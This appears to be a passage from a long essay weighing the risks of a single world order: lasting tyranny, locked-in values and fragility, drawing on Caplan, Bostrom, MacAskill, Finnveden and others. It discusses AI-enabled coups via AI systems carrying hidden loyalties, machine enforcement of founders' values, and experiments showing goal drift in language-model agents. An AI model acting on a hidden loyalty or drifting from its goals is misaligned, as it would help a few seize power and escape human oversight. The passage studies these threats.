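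Caplan thinks that successors lost their faith mainly because they could see how other people lived. Senior officials were the most likely to travel. In September 1989 Boris Yeltsin, a former member of the Soviet leadership, visited an ordinary supermarket near Houston, and he later wrote that the full shelves had made him despair for the Soviet people. Within two years he was president of Russia. A regime can keep its officials from seeing this by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then stops learning from other countries, and in the long run may become so weak that a neighbour can overthrow it at little risk.

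A world government's officials would have no richer country to visit, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it, since "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". He allows that a few totalitarian states could achieve the same result without uniting, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, where three of them divide the world. Each would need only to keep up with rivals as stagnant as itself, so the number of powers matters less than whether any of them is free.

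Caplan also estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He gave one unconditional estimate and several that depend on particular conditions.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries doesn't fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
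| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents are free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

He calls these figures guesses and gives them so that others can see exactly where they disagree. The figures imply that he gave at most a one-in-five chance to the number of countries falling to one, because a quarter of one fifth is already 5 per cent. On the blog Econlib (2008) he added that he had never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. The law professor Ilya Somin, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, also fears a world tyranny but puts its chance within a century or two of unification at "far less than 50%".

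The difference between 0.1 and 25 per cent doesn't measure how much danger unification would add, because the tyranny might come first, with a tyrant uniting the world by conquest. Caplan thinks this unlikely, because he expects any world government to begin democratically. When Bostrom suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subdue the others, Caplan answered that modern communications would prevent it from keeping the secret for long enough. Anyone who finds that answer too confident, as MacAskill and Hadshar probably would, should put the overall risk above Caplan's 5 per cent.

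### What the subjects would lose

Between 1949 and 1961 about 2.7 million people, roughly one in seven, left East Germany for the West, until the government built a wall to keep the rest in. People under a world tyranny would have nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* objects first that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". Losing that option would also affect people who never meant to leave, because governments that want to keep their workers and capital have some reason to treat them well.

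People would also lose the chance to compare governments. Caplan points out that when governments try different policies side by side, everyone can see which work best. Subjects of a world tyranny might know that they were poor and afraid, but they would have no existing example of a government that did better.

Finally, people living under a world tyranny could get no help from other countries, because there would be none. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from power in January 1979, after about a quarter of the population had died under the regime. Foreign governments also help by broadcasting uncensored news, sheltering exiles and supplying rebels.

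All three protections are unreliable even now. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian in France to discuss Jewish refugees from Germany and Austria, and almost no country offered to take many more. Vietnam invaded Cambodia mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking its border villages, and the United States and China condemned the invasion. A single order would therefore take away only a chance of escape or rescue, and many victims of tyranny never had that chance.

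### Rulers who need fewer people

A tyrant needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers to pay for both. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by replacing the people who might refuse.

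Davidson et al. describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a hidden loyalty, which the systems might pass on to later ones they helped design, and nobody would notice until the systems were running an army. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that was far better than any human at planning, hacking and designing weapons. If such a coup captured one country among many, the others could still contain it, but a coup within a singleton would capture the only army in the world.

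Caplan expected technology to matter mostly inside the ruling party. In his view better surveillance would add little, because the later Soviet Union needed to jail only a few thousand dissidents a year to keep its people in fear. He thought the real threat to such a regime was a secret sceptic rising to the top, and he imagined future regimes using brain scans or genetic tests to find one. AI offers a simpler method. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have trained an AI to be a close copy of himself and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, leaving no sceptics to find.

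The same essay suggests that the people likeliest to become world dictators would be more sadistic, narcissistic and psychopathic than average. MacAskill is thinking of past dictators, but the contest model gives another reason to expect this. A larger prize draws more effort from those who want it most, and control of the world is the largest prize a power-hungry person could seek.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that democracy, public schools and the welfare state survive partly because owners of capital need workers and governments need soldiers. Capable AI and robots would end that need, he argues, and rulers would then have no selfish reason to keep these institutions. He presents this as a possible catastrophe, not the most likely outcome. On Fang's reading, Kant thought rivalry between states gave rulers a reason to leave their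 subjects free. If Carvalho is right, that incentive would disappear too, because a ruler with automated factories and armies would gain nothing from his subjects' freedom.

Rulers also need people to accept them, and AI may help them win that acceptance. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Rival parties in a free country could use such systems against one another, but if a single authority controlled them, people might hear only one side.

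Machines could also make a coup harder. Human soldiers may obey illegal orders out of fear or ambition, but engineers could build military AI systems that refused all such orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this, along with outside inspections for hidden loyalties and a rule that no small group has sole access to the most powerful systems. These safeguards would still depend on the people who could rewrite the systems' instructions. Foreign governments would have a strong interest in detecting such a change within one country, but only people living under a world authority could watch it.

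### Four leaders instead of one

A deliberately simple model shows why MacAskill and Hadshar would rather have a coalition of democracies run the first AGI project. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If one leader controls the project, the risk of an attempt is 20 per cent. If n leaders must all collude, and their intentions are independent, the risk is 0.2ⁿ. For four leaders, that is 0.16 per cent, 125 times lower than for one.

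The 20 per cent figure is only an example, and the model counts intentions, many of which would never be realized. More importantly, the result depends on assumptions that a real coalition might not meet. The variations below all keep the 20 per cent figure.

| Who controls the project | Chance of an autocratic attempt |
|---|---|
| One leader | 20% |
| Four leaders who must all agree | 0.16% |
| Eight leaders, any five of whom can act | 1.0% |
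| Four leaders who must all agree but respond to the same events | 1.8% |
| Four leaders, with a 10% chance that one of them can act alone | 2.1% |
| Four leaders who must all agree, over 20 terms of office | 3.2% |

The row with eight leaders assumes a simple majority among the eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to take part, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Germany. Five leaders must collude rather than four, but there are 56 possible groups of five, which offsets at least some of the added safety. The coalition's safety therefore depends on its voting rule as well as its size.

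The next row allows for correlated motives. It assumes that one time in ten, something like a war scare or a popular new ideology raises each leader's chance of autocratic intent to 65 per cent, and that the chance is otherwise 15 per cent, so the average is still 20. The risk rises more than elevenfold because leaders tend to develop autocratic intent at the same time. Something similar happened in Europe between the world wars, when parliamentary government collapsed in Italy, Poland, Germany, Austria and several other countries within about fifteen years. A commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note suggested that a coalition might make such waves more common. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home, so if national elections decided who ran the world, the same movement could compete in all of them and win control of several governments at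 once.

One member could also take control of the project. If the data centres stood on American soil and American engineers ran them, a president might be able to change the system's instructions before the other governments found out. Even a one-in-ten chance of this would make up almost all of the remaining risk. Adding more members would hardly reduce it, and putting the hardware and the keys under joint control would work better.

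The last row accounts for changes of leadership, since every new group of four brings a fresh risk. Over 200 terms of five years each, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 27 per cent. This supports MacAskill and Hadshar's proposal that the first arrangement should expire after a fixed term, though the members would still have to agree on what came next. Even so, every version with several leaders is far safer than leaving a single leader in charge for the same length of time.

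A country could also take control of a world democracy legally. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that once people can create digital citizens, or raise children with machines, a country could quickly multiply its population and win every vote. They would therefore fix each country's share of the votes in advance, though the shares might become badly out of proportion. The commenter replied that factions within a democracy could multiply in the same way.

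### Large democracies and competing tyrannies

Defenders of a world government can point out that size has not destroyed democracy so far. The United States has grown from about 4 million people in 1790 to some 340 million, and India has more than 1.4 billion. In 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, censored the press and jailed more than 100,000 people, but in 1977 she called an election, lost it and left office. India's democracy has weakened since, and the V-Dem Institute in Sweden has classed the country as an "electoral autocracy" in its reports since 2021. But small countries have had similar troubles, and V-Dem has given the same label to Hungary, which has fewer than 10 million people.

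These examples are relevant to Kant's claim that laws lose their force as states grow. They are much weaker evidence about a state with no outsiders, because every large democracy has had foreign critics, trading partners and enemies. Historians still debate why Gandhi called the election, and one suggested reason is that she cared about her reputation abroad.

A world electorate might also be more willing to accept authoritarian rule than voters in today's richer democracies. MacAskill and Hadshar cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the armed forces or by a strong leader. In the countries they expect to join an AGI coalition, only 31 per cent did. People who approve of such government in a survey would not necessarily vote to abolish elections, but the result is one reason why MacAskill and Hadshar prefer a coalition of democracies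 to a government that everyone elects.

Koenig-Archibugi rejects the idea that a world government would have to bring global tyranny, and Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic one might protect people from tyranny better than the present system does. An authority with a monopoly of force could stop a would-be conqueror, and it could depose a Pol Pot without waiting for him to attack a neighbour. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, notes that a regime seeking permanent power would first have to dominate a large part of the world, and that no totalitarian state has come close. If a peaceful federation already had a monopoly of force, a faction could skip that step by taking over its government. Bostrom's suggestion is therefore right only if the federation prevents more conquests than it suffers takeovers, and Caplan thought there was "at least a modest probability"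 of a takeover.

The strongest reply is that rivalry itself creates tyrannies. In 1931 Stalin told factory managers that the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up before they crushed it. He used this to justify forcing peasants off their land to pay for heavy industry. Brian Downing's *The Military Revolution and Political Change* (1992) finds the same pattern much earlier. Many parts of medieval Europe had assemblies that limited the power of kings. Where rulers had to pay for large wars with their own subjects' money, as in Prussia and France, they pushed the assemblies aside. England was protected by the sea and kept its parliament.

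Outside powers also help tyrants. Soviet tanks restored communist rule in Hungary in 1956 and ended Czechoslovakia's reforms in 1968, while the United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran and Guatemala. Without rival powers, there would have been no reason for any of these interventions.

Rivalry protects freedom only if free countries are stronger than unfree ones. They were in the Cold War, and Soviet officials concluded that they had to reform. If Carvalho is right that machines will make a country's strength independent of its people, unfree countries may no longer fall behind, and competition could leave a world of several tyrannies, much like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. People there would be hardly better off than under one tyrant, unless at least one power stayed free and was willing to take them in.

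## Could a single order make mistaken values permanent?

A world order could hold mistaken values permanently without being a tyranny. In 1750 nearly every government accepted slavery, and a world authority founded by free agreement among them would probably have protected it in law. Instead, a few countries turned against the slave trade before the rest, and Britain used its navy and money to press others to give it up. Disagreement between governments thus corrected a mistake that almost all of them had once shared. A single authority would have no other governments to press it to change, and future technology might let it preserve its founders' mistakes for far longer than any past government could.

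### What lock-in means

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. In global value lock-in, the feature is what powerful people or machines care about. The powerful might have ended up with many different values before lock-in, but afterwards they all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

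Suppose the two powers of the opening example are about to merge, and a party that wants elections and a party that wants hereditary rule have equal chances of writing the charter. The democrats win, and their charter leaves only a 1 per cent chance that hereditary rule will ever return. That is lock-in, even if the voters replace their government every four years and rewrite most of its laws every century. MacAskill's example, in an essay for Forethought, is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligence. Either government might change greatly over the centuries, but which one dominated could still affect everything that followed.

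Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* defines lock-in differently, as a state in which key aspects of civilisation are "almost impossible to change". This fits a contented dictator badly, since he could change his mind if he wanted to. The newer definition includes him. Finnveden and colleagues admit its drawback, which is that it also includes a society that has thought carefully for centuries and remains open to argument, but is unlikely to be persuaded.

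Their main claim is that AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They don't claim that anyone will do it. Their argument has three steps, and each depends on a different assumption.

### Storing the goal

Founders have long tried to bind their successors in writing, but a text preserves only a small part of what its writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created. Finnveden and colleagues think a future institution could store whole minds instead. It could train an AI on the founders' views, using many difficult cases, or keep digital copies of the founders' brains if that becomes possible. Centuries later, it could run one of these minds and ask it to judge a case the founders never imagined.

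Keeping such a record intact is relatively easy. Suppose the institution keeps several copies of each digit, each copy has a 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next inspection, and inspectors then reset every copy to the majority value. The majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in two billion with eleven. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the copies must be far enough apart that no single fire or meteorite can destroy most of them.

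However, a perfect copy of the goal doesn't settle what the goal means. If the charter protects "every person", someone must eventually rule on whether a digital mind is a person. The stored judge would have to learn a lot about the new world before answering, and learning might change its outlook. Finnveden and colleagues note that error correction guards against damage to the data but not against changes that result from processing the data correctly.

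### Checking the machines

The second step is to staff the institution with AI systems that keep pursuing the founders' goals. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in would require solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems would not have to be smarter than people, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competitors. If people never solve even this version but keep building more capable AI, Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned AI to end up in charge.

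MacAskill describes how machines might enforce a constitution. A government trains an AI to understand the constitution and want it enforced, builds every police and military robot to obey the constitution, and stores copies of the original AI in many places. The working systems change as they learn, so the government periodically reloads the original to check them. He compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

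Finnveden and his co-authors add other precautions. The institution could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested, and could have each one supervised by a copy that had seen less of the world. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original judge and give each the evidence in a different order. If their rulings depended on that order, something other than the founders' values would be influencing them.

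Hanson doubts that any of this would keep values fixed. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review on his blog Overcoming Bias, he points out that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last indefinitely, but it decays as programmers alter one part after another until the whole becomes too tangled to change. In a later post, *Will World Government Rot?*, he finds the same pattern in legal systems and empires. But all of these institutions were run by people with their own aims, who had to keep adapting them to a changing world. An institution with loyal machines could avoid the problem of people's competing aims. If it could also halt technology and philosophy, it could avoid much of the need to adapt, though halting them would do terrible harm.

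Experiments show that goal drift is a real problem in today's AI agents. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave language models a goal and followed them through more than 100,000 tokens, the small units of text they process. Every agent drifted further when the task required it to adapt over a long period and something in its surroundings pushed it away from that goal. Newer agents did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Told to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, they mostly kept to this goal under pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to recover.

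We can't learn much about a million years from these short simulations. The newer result suggests a weak point in the plan, since a freshly loaded judge may have to read the records of the systems it is checking. A vote among copies helps only if their errors are independent. If 101 copies each had a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case for unrelated reasons, the majority would almost never be wrong, but if a single bad argument persuaded all of them, they would all vote the wrong way. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could train weak systems to recognise such arguments and keep the others away from them. They regard this step as less certain than the other two, because they know of no convincing objection to complete stability but can't rule out every source of drift.

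### Suppressing challengers

In the third step, the institution prevents anyone from overthrowing it. This assumes that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance, which would make it a singleton. It would then have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction or a rival institution, and from settling parts of space it didn't control.

To show that a single order could afford to watch its whole population, Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which each person has an AI watching them all the time. In 2022, renting about as much computing power as a human brain probably uses cost $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for each person watched. That is more than six times the world's average income. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. After ten years, the same surveillance would cost $14,600 a year at the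 slower rate, which is still more than the average income. At the faster rate it would cost $292, which is about 2 per cent of average income and less than the world now spends per person on its armies. Finnveden and colleagues also expect AGI to make everyone much richer, and think that far less surveillance would probably be enough.

Hanson objects that no power is likely to become dominant. He thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could come close to producing a permanent ruler, the one in which a single AI rapidly improves itself until it outmatches everyone else, and he has long been sceptical of that scenario. This is a good objection to lock-in by conquest, but it has little force against lock-in by treaty, because governments that agreed to unite would create the dominant power themselves.

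He adds that any ruler of the Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so nothing would last for ever. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that aliens could end a lock-in. A billion years is still about 200,000 times as long as recorded history.

### Would reflection correct the mistake?

Even an institution that never drifted might improve if everyone who reflected for long enough arrived at the same values. Some readers of early drafts of Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) believed that even a world dictator would eventually work out what was good and come to want it. Finnveden and colleagues concede that if all serious reflection led to the same values, many different values could be locked in only by institutions that refused to reflect.

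This hope has some basis. People with very different beliefs agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many moral disagreements stem from factual ones. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Superintelligent advisers could settle many of these factual questions and point out errors in reasoning.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced. They argue in their essay that people agree about health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only the satisfaction of preferences both want to cure diseases today. But with enough technology, the first might want to create minds in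 constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second would see as a waste.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect disagreement to last whichever theory of ethics is correct. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may strike most people as alien, and people may ignore them or prefer not to find out about them. If there are no such truths, nothing would draw people who began with different values and reflected in different ways towards the same conclusion. This argument is more convincing about fine details than about gross errors, because it concerns whether nearly everyone would agree on what makes a future close to the best possible, and abolishing slavery would take much less agreement than that.

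Reflection also corrects nothing unless those in power listen to it. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and a world ruler would never have to answer a foreign critic. But competition between states doesn't always correct mistaken values either. Slaves could revolt and campaign, and some governments took their side. Chickens can do neither, and the existence of nearly 200 independent states has not helped them much. People now slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, which may be a moral catastrophe if chickens can suffer.

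### From ten years in power to permanence

A government would not need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those 10 years to do the same for the next 20, and those 20 to do the same for the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the speed a rocket needs to escape Earth's gravity.

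If the periods keep doubling, ten of them total 10,230 years and 27 total 1.3 billion years. The chance of getting that far depends on what probability "very likely" stands for.

| Chance of surviving each period | Chance of lasting 10,230 years | Chance of lasting 1.3 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 6% |
| 99% | 90% | 76% |

These chances are high because each period is twice as long as the one before but no riskier, so the risk per year keeps halving. If every period lasted 10 years, a ruler with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. The argument therefore depends on the doubling, which MacAskill assumes rather than derives.

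History offers little support for the idea that a single order could make its values permanent. The Tokugawa shoguns were secure for two centuries but eventually fell. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by Sandberg, which found that if nobody aged, the average dictator would rule for only four years longer, so most dictators evidently fall for other reasons. MacAskill answers that technology could remove these other reasons at about the same time, including disloyal subordinates, foreign enemies and unexpected inventions.

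Mistaken values could become permanent without anyone planning it. Leaders might at first only want to keep their jobs during a period of dangerously fast change, and so build surveillance systems and loyal robots. Once these existed, making the regime more durable would take little extra effort, and the leaders might later make particular laws or beliefs permanent too. The point of no return could come well before anyone had the means to make a regime permanent, and people might not notice when they passed it.

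The chance of lock-in also grows over time, as Holden Karnofsky (2021) points out in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*. A society that wants to stay open has to prevent lock-in every year, because a government that wants to end change may need to succeed only once. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1 per cent each year, the cumulative chance over a thousand years would be about 63 per cent.

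The same process could work in favour of caution. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could pause its development for a month to think, then extend the pause if it needed longer. Or it could invite every country to a one-month convention to write a world constitution, and the delegates could adopt a temporary one lasting a year. Governments might accept such steps even if they would reject a pause of several decades.

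But a ruler who extends his emergency powers one month at a time can offer the same reasons. The two cases differ only if someone else can refuse the next extension, and in a singleton that person would have to be inside the system. Hanson makes a related criticism of MacAskill's earlier proposal that humanity should spend centuries debating its values before settling them. An authority strong enough to protect that debate and limit competition between nations might itself make the world's values permanent, probably much sooner than competition would.

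### Lock-in without a single order

A divided world can become locked in too. Karnofsky lists sources of change that technology might remove, including ageing, natural disasters and governments' limited control over their subjects. He thinks competition between societies would be the hardest to remove. But it could disappear without unification if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, perhaps in a treaty enforced by AI, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack. Each power could then run its own machine-enforced constitution for as long as it liked.

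Under strong defence-dominance, having many powers would offer less protection than it does now. Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge by invading. If no invasion could succeed, neighbours who disapproved of a tyranny could not remove it this way. Its people would also find it hard to escape, since a government that could keep out every army could probably also stop them from leaving.

The first allocation of star systems might last for ever. If settlers could keep whatever they reached first, the strongest groups at that moment would hold most of the universe's resources from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed scheme might rest on a moral error that nobody could later undo. MacAskill thinks the allocation could come soon after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, because a few minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would probably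 be enough to send small spacecraft throughout the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

Failing to unite could also be irreversible. Sandberg warned that colonists who travel far enough apart can no longer enforce rules on one another, and Finnveden and colleagues count such a scattering of independent groups as a lock-in event. Delaying unification therefore keeps the choice open only until the colonists leave, though people who united and regretted it might also be unable to undo it.

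A divided world does spread the risk. Suppose that any independent power, or a single world authority, has a one-in-five chance of ending up with good values. The single authority would then have an 80 per cent chance of governing the whole world badly. With ten equal powers, the share of the world that was well governed would still be a fifth on average, but the chance that all of it was badly governed would fall to 11 per cent. This works only if the powers' values develop independently and war or competition doesn't favour the worst of them. Karnofsky thinks continued military competition might favour the worst, and fill the galaxy with aggressive beings that did little but work.

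### Keeping a good order open to correction

A permanent ban on slavery would be a form of lock-in, and hardly anyone would object to it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that some stability may be necessary to prevent worse values from taking over later. They think the best arrangement might be an institution that resisted every change except those from a few approved sources, such as elections or moral reflection.

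The US Constitution shows how much depends on which rules are protected from change. It shielded two compromises from amendment. The far worse one stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves, but the protection expired in 1808, which limited the damage. Congress banned the trade from the first day of that year. The other gives every state the same number of senators, and no state can lose this equality without its consent. In 1790 the largest state had about 13 times as many people as the smallest, and now it has nearly 70 times as many. If equal representation is a mistake, even a large majority of Americans could not correct it through an ordinary amendment.

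A machine-run constitution would make this choice harder, because the methods that detect drift can also mistake moral progress for drift. One of the tests in *AGI and Lock-in* gives an earlier version of a system a summary of what its better-informed successor now wants. If the earlier version is sure that the successor has broken a rule the earlier version never wanted broken, the institution treats the successor as corrupted. A judge preserved from 1750 might well have concluded that his successors had been corrupted if he heard that they had freed every slave and abolished the property rights he had sworn to protect. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that their methods would suppress changes that come from learning as well as from error. The founders would have to tell the machines in advance which kinds of change to accept.

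Elections might not be enough either. MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be artificial, and their makers would choose what these minds wanted. A dictator could create citizens who sincerely supported him and would then have no need to spy on them. Even without a dictator, if each generation designed its successors to share its moral opinions, people could vote freely for thousands of years and never produce a majority for change. To stay correctable, an order would therefore have to limit what its government, and perhaps its citizens, could build into new minds.

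## Is one order more fragile than many?

A world authority that avoided both tyranny and permanently mistaken values might still fail in more ordinary ways. It could ruin the economy with a bad plan, ban a technology that people badly needed, or stop improving. States have often done these things while their neighbours carried on, but if a singleton did them, everyone would suffer. Bostrom considers this a major risk of a singleton.

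He notes that emigration, foreign intervention and the example of better-run countries can limit the damage when a state is stagnant or tyrannical. Competitors may also overtake a stagnant state, and inventions from abroad may gradually reach it. In the autumn of 1978 Deng Xiaoping visited Japan and Singapore, both much richer than China, and by the end of 1980 his government had set up four coastal zones for foreign firms. None of this can happen to a singleton, because there is nobody outside it to compete with or learn from.

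### Ten baskets

Suppose any government has a 10 per cent chance, over some long period, of failing so badly that everything it governs is lost. The world could have one government or ten equal ones whose failures are independent.

| Share of the world lost | One authority | Ten polities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| One tenth | – | 39% |
| Two tenths | – | 19% |
| Three to nine tenths | – | 7% |
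| Everything | 10% | One in ten billion |

The average loss is 10 per cent of the world whether the world is united or divided. Division makes it much more likely that something goes wrong somewhere, but it almost rules out losing everything. Someone who thought losing the whole world was exactly ten times as bad as losing a tenth of it would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. Most people would think it far more than ten times as bad, because if only a tenth is lost, the rest can still have a future.

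Survivors can also repair the damage, and only this reduces the average loss. If they restore half of what fails, the average loss drops from 10 per cent to 5. The benefit of repair grows with time. Over ten such periods, a single authority that could not recover would have a 65 per cent chance of failing. If there were many polities, and each failed one had an even chance of recovering in each period, only about a sixth of the world would be in a failed state at any one time.

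But a single authority that could reform itself just as reliably would also spend only a sixth of its time in failure. The argument therefore depends on whether outsiders make recovery more likely. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could deliberately keep a variety of societies so that its regions could learn from one another. The United States does something like this. Wisconsin passed the first American law on unemployment insurance in 1932, three years before Congress set up a national scheme. But regions can experiment only with what the centre leaves to them, and the centre may be wrong about what to leave.

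The table's figures also depend on polities failing for unrelated reasons. If a shared cause had a 5 per cent chance of ruining all ten, and each polity's total risk stayed at 10 per cent, the chance of losing all ten would rise from one in ten billion to 5 per cent. The commenter on MacAskill and Hadshar's note who feared waves of like-minded election winners recommended designing global institutions to survive several failures at once, especially correlated ones.

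Independent governments often copy one another's mistakes. In the late 1920s most trading countries had tied their currencies to gold, which spread the Great Depression from one to the next. Britain left gold in 1931, while France stayed until 1936. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that the countries that left earlier had recovered faster. Division didn't prevent the failure, but it let governments leave gold at different times, and the late ones could see what had worked.

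### When one failure is enough

Many polities can be more dangerous than one if a single failure can destroy the whole world. If each of ten polities has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With 50 polities it is over 99 per cent. A single authority no more reckless than any one of them would reduce the risk to 10 per cent.

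The disaster needn't come from malice. Bostrom and two colleagues use the term "unilateralist's curse" for cases in which several people share the same goals but judge the evidence differently, and any one of them can act alone. The person who most overestimates the benefits of acting then decides for everybody. Fifty scientists might all want to save lives, but one of them could still publish a dangerous recipe because they wrongly thought it was safe.

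Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) builds a case for global governance on this kind of failure. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, no mechanism reliably solves the gravest problems between states, and people have a wide range of motives, with a few wishing to destroy. Devastation means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than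 half in world GDP lasting over a decade.

Bostrom divides the dangers into four types, and a single order would help with them to very different degrees.

In his "type 1" case, mass destruction becomes too easy. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines that it had required only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, which would be over 8,000 people today. He estimates that halving their number through persuasion might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. States would have to catch would-be attackers in advance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones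 around the neck, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 a person each year, this would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

A world authority would add something only if some states refused to keep such a watch. Suppose that each year 190 governments each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing a fatal attack, and ten careless ones each have a 1 in 100 chance. The total yearly risk is about 11 per cent. If an authority made the ten meet the standard of the rest, the risk would fall to 2 per cent. Merging all 200 police forces would reduce it further only if the merged force did better work, because it would still have to watch the same 8 billion people.

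"Type 2a" covers weapons that give a few powerful states a strong reason to use them. During the Cold War neither superpower could expect to destroy all the other's submarines, so a first strike invited retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to strike first. Unification would help most in such cases, because it would remove the rival as well as reduce the number of actors able to launch. Bostrom points out that the superpowers could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their nuclear weapons, but tried for decades and failed to agree on it. Better policing at home would not have helped them. Bostrom also notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

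In "type 2b", a great many people each do a little harm. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. He guesses that if a harmful act saved people even 1 per cent of their income, half the world might do it. A government could tax or ban the act without spying on anyone, since pollution takes time to build up and is easy to notice. The difficulty is getting every government to do so. A world authority could solve this, and a well-enforced treaty might too.

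Bostrom's "Type 0" covers disasters caused by bad luck in experiments that even perfectly coordinated governments would approve after ordinary checks, so a single order would give no protection from them. In 1954, for example, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands.

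### How vulnerable is the world?

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the capacity for surveillance and global enforcement might have to exist before it is needed, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days while a treaty takes years. He does not judge whether building that capacity would be desirable overall, and he concedes that it would create a risk of its own and that a world government would be a single point of failure. His argument supports only an authority able to prevent devastation, which could even be one dominant superpower, not one that also makes states cooperate on everything else.

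Hanson criticised Bostrom's paper in a 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the dangers of stronger governance because they were well known. Hanson answers that someone looking for new advantages of governance in the far future should look for new disadvantages too. He also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, and says he has never seen a data series that shows it. The post quotes Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend and found no strong one. By one index, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal for their price. Heavier weapons also need large teams to support them.

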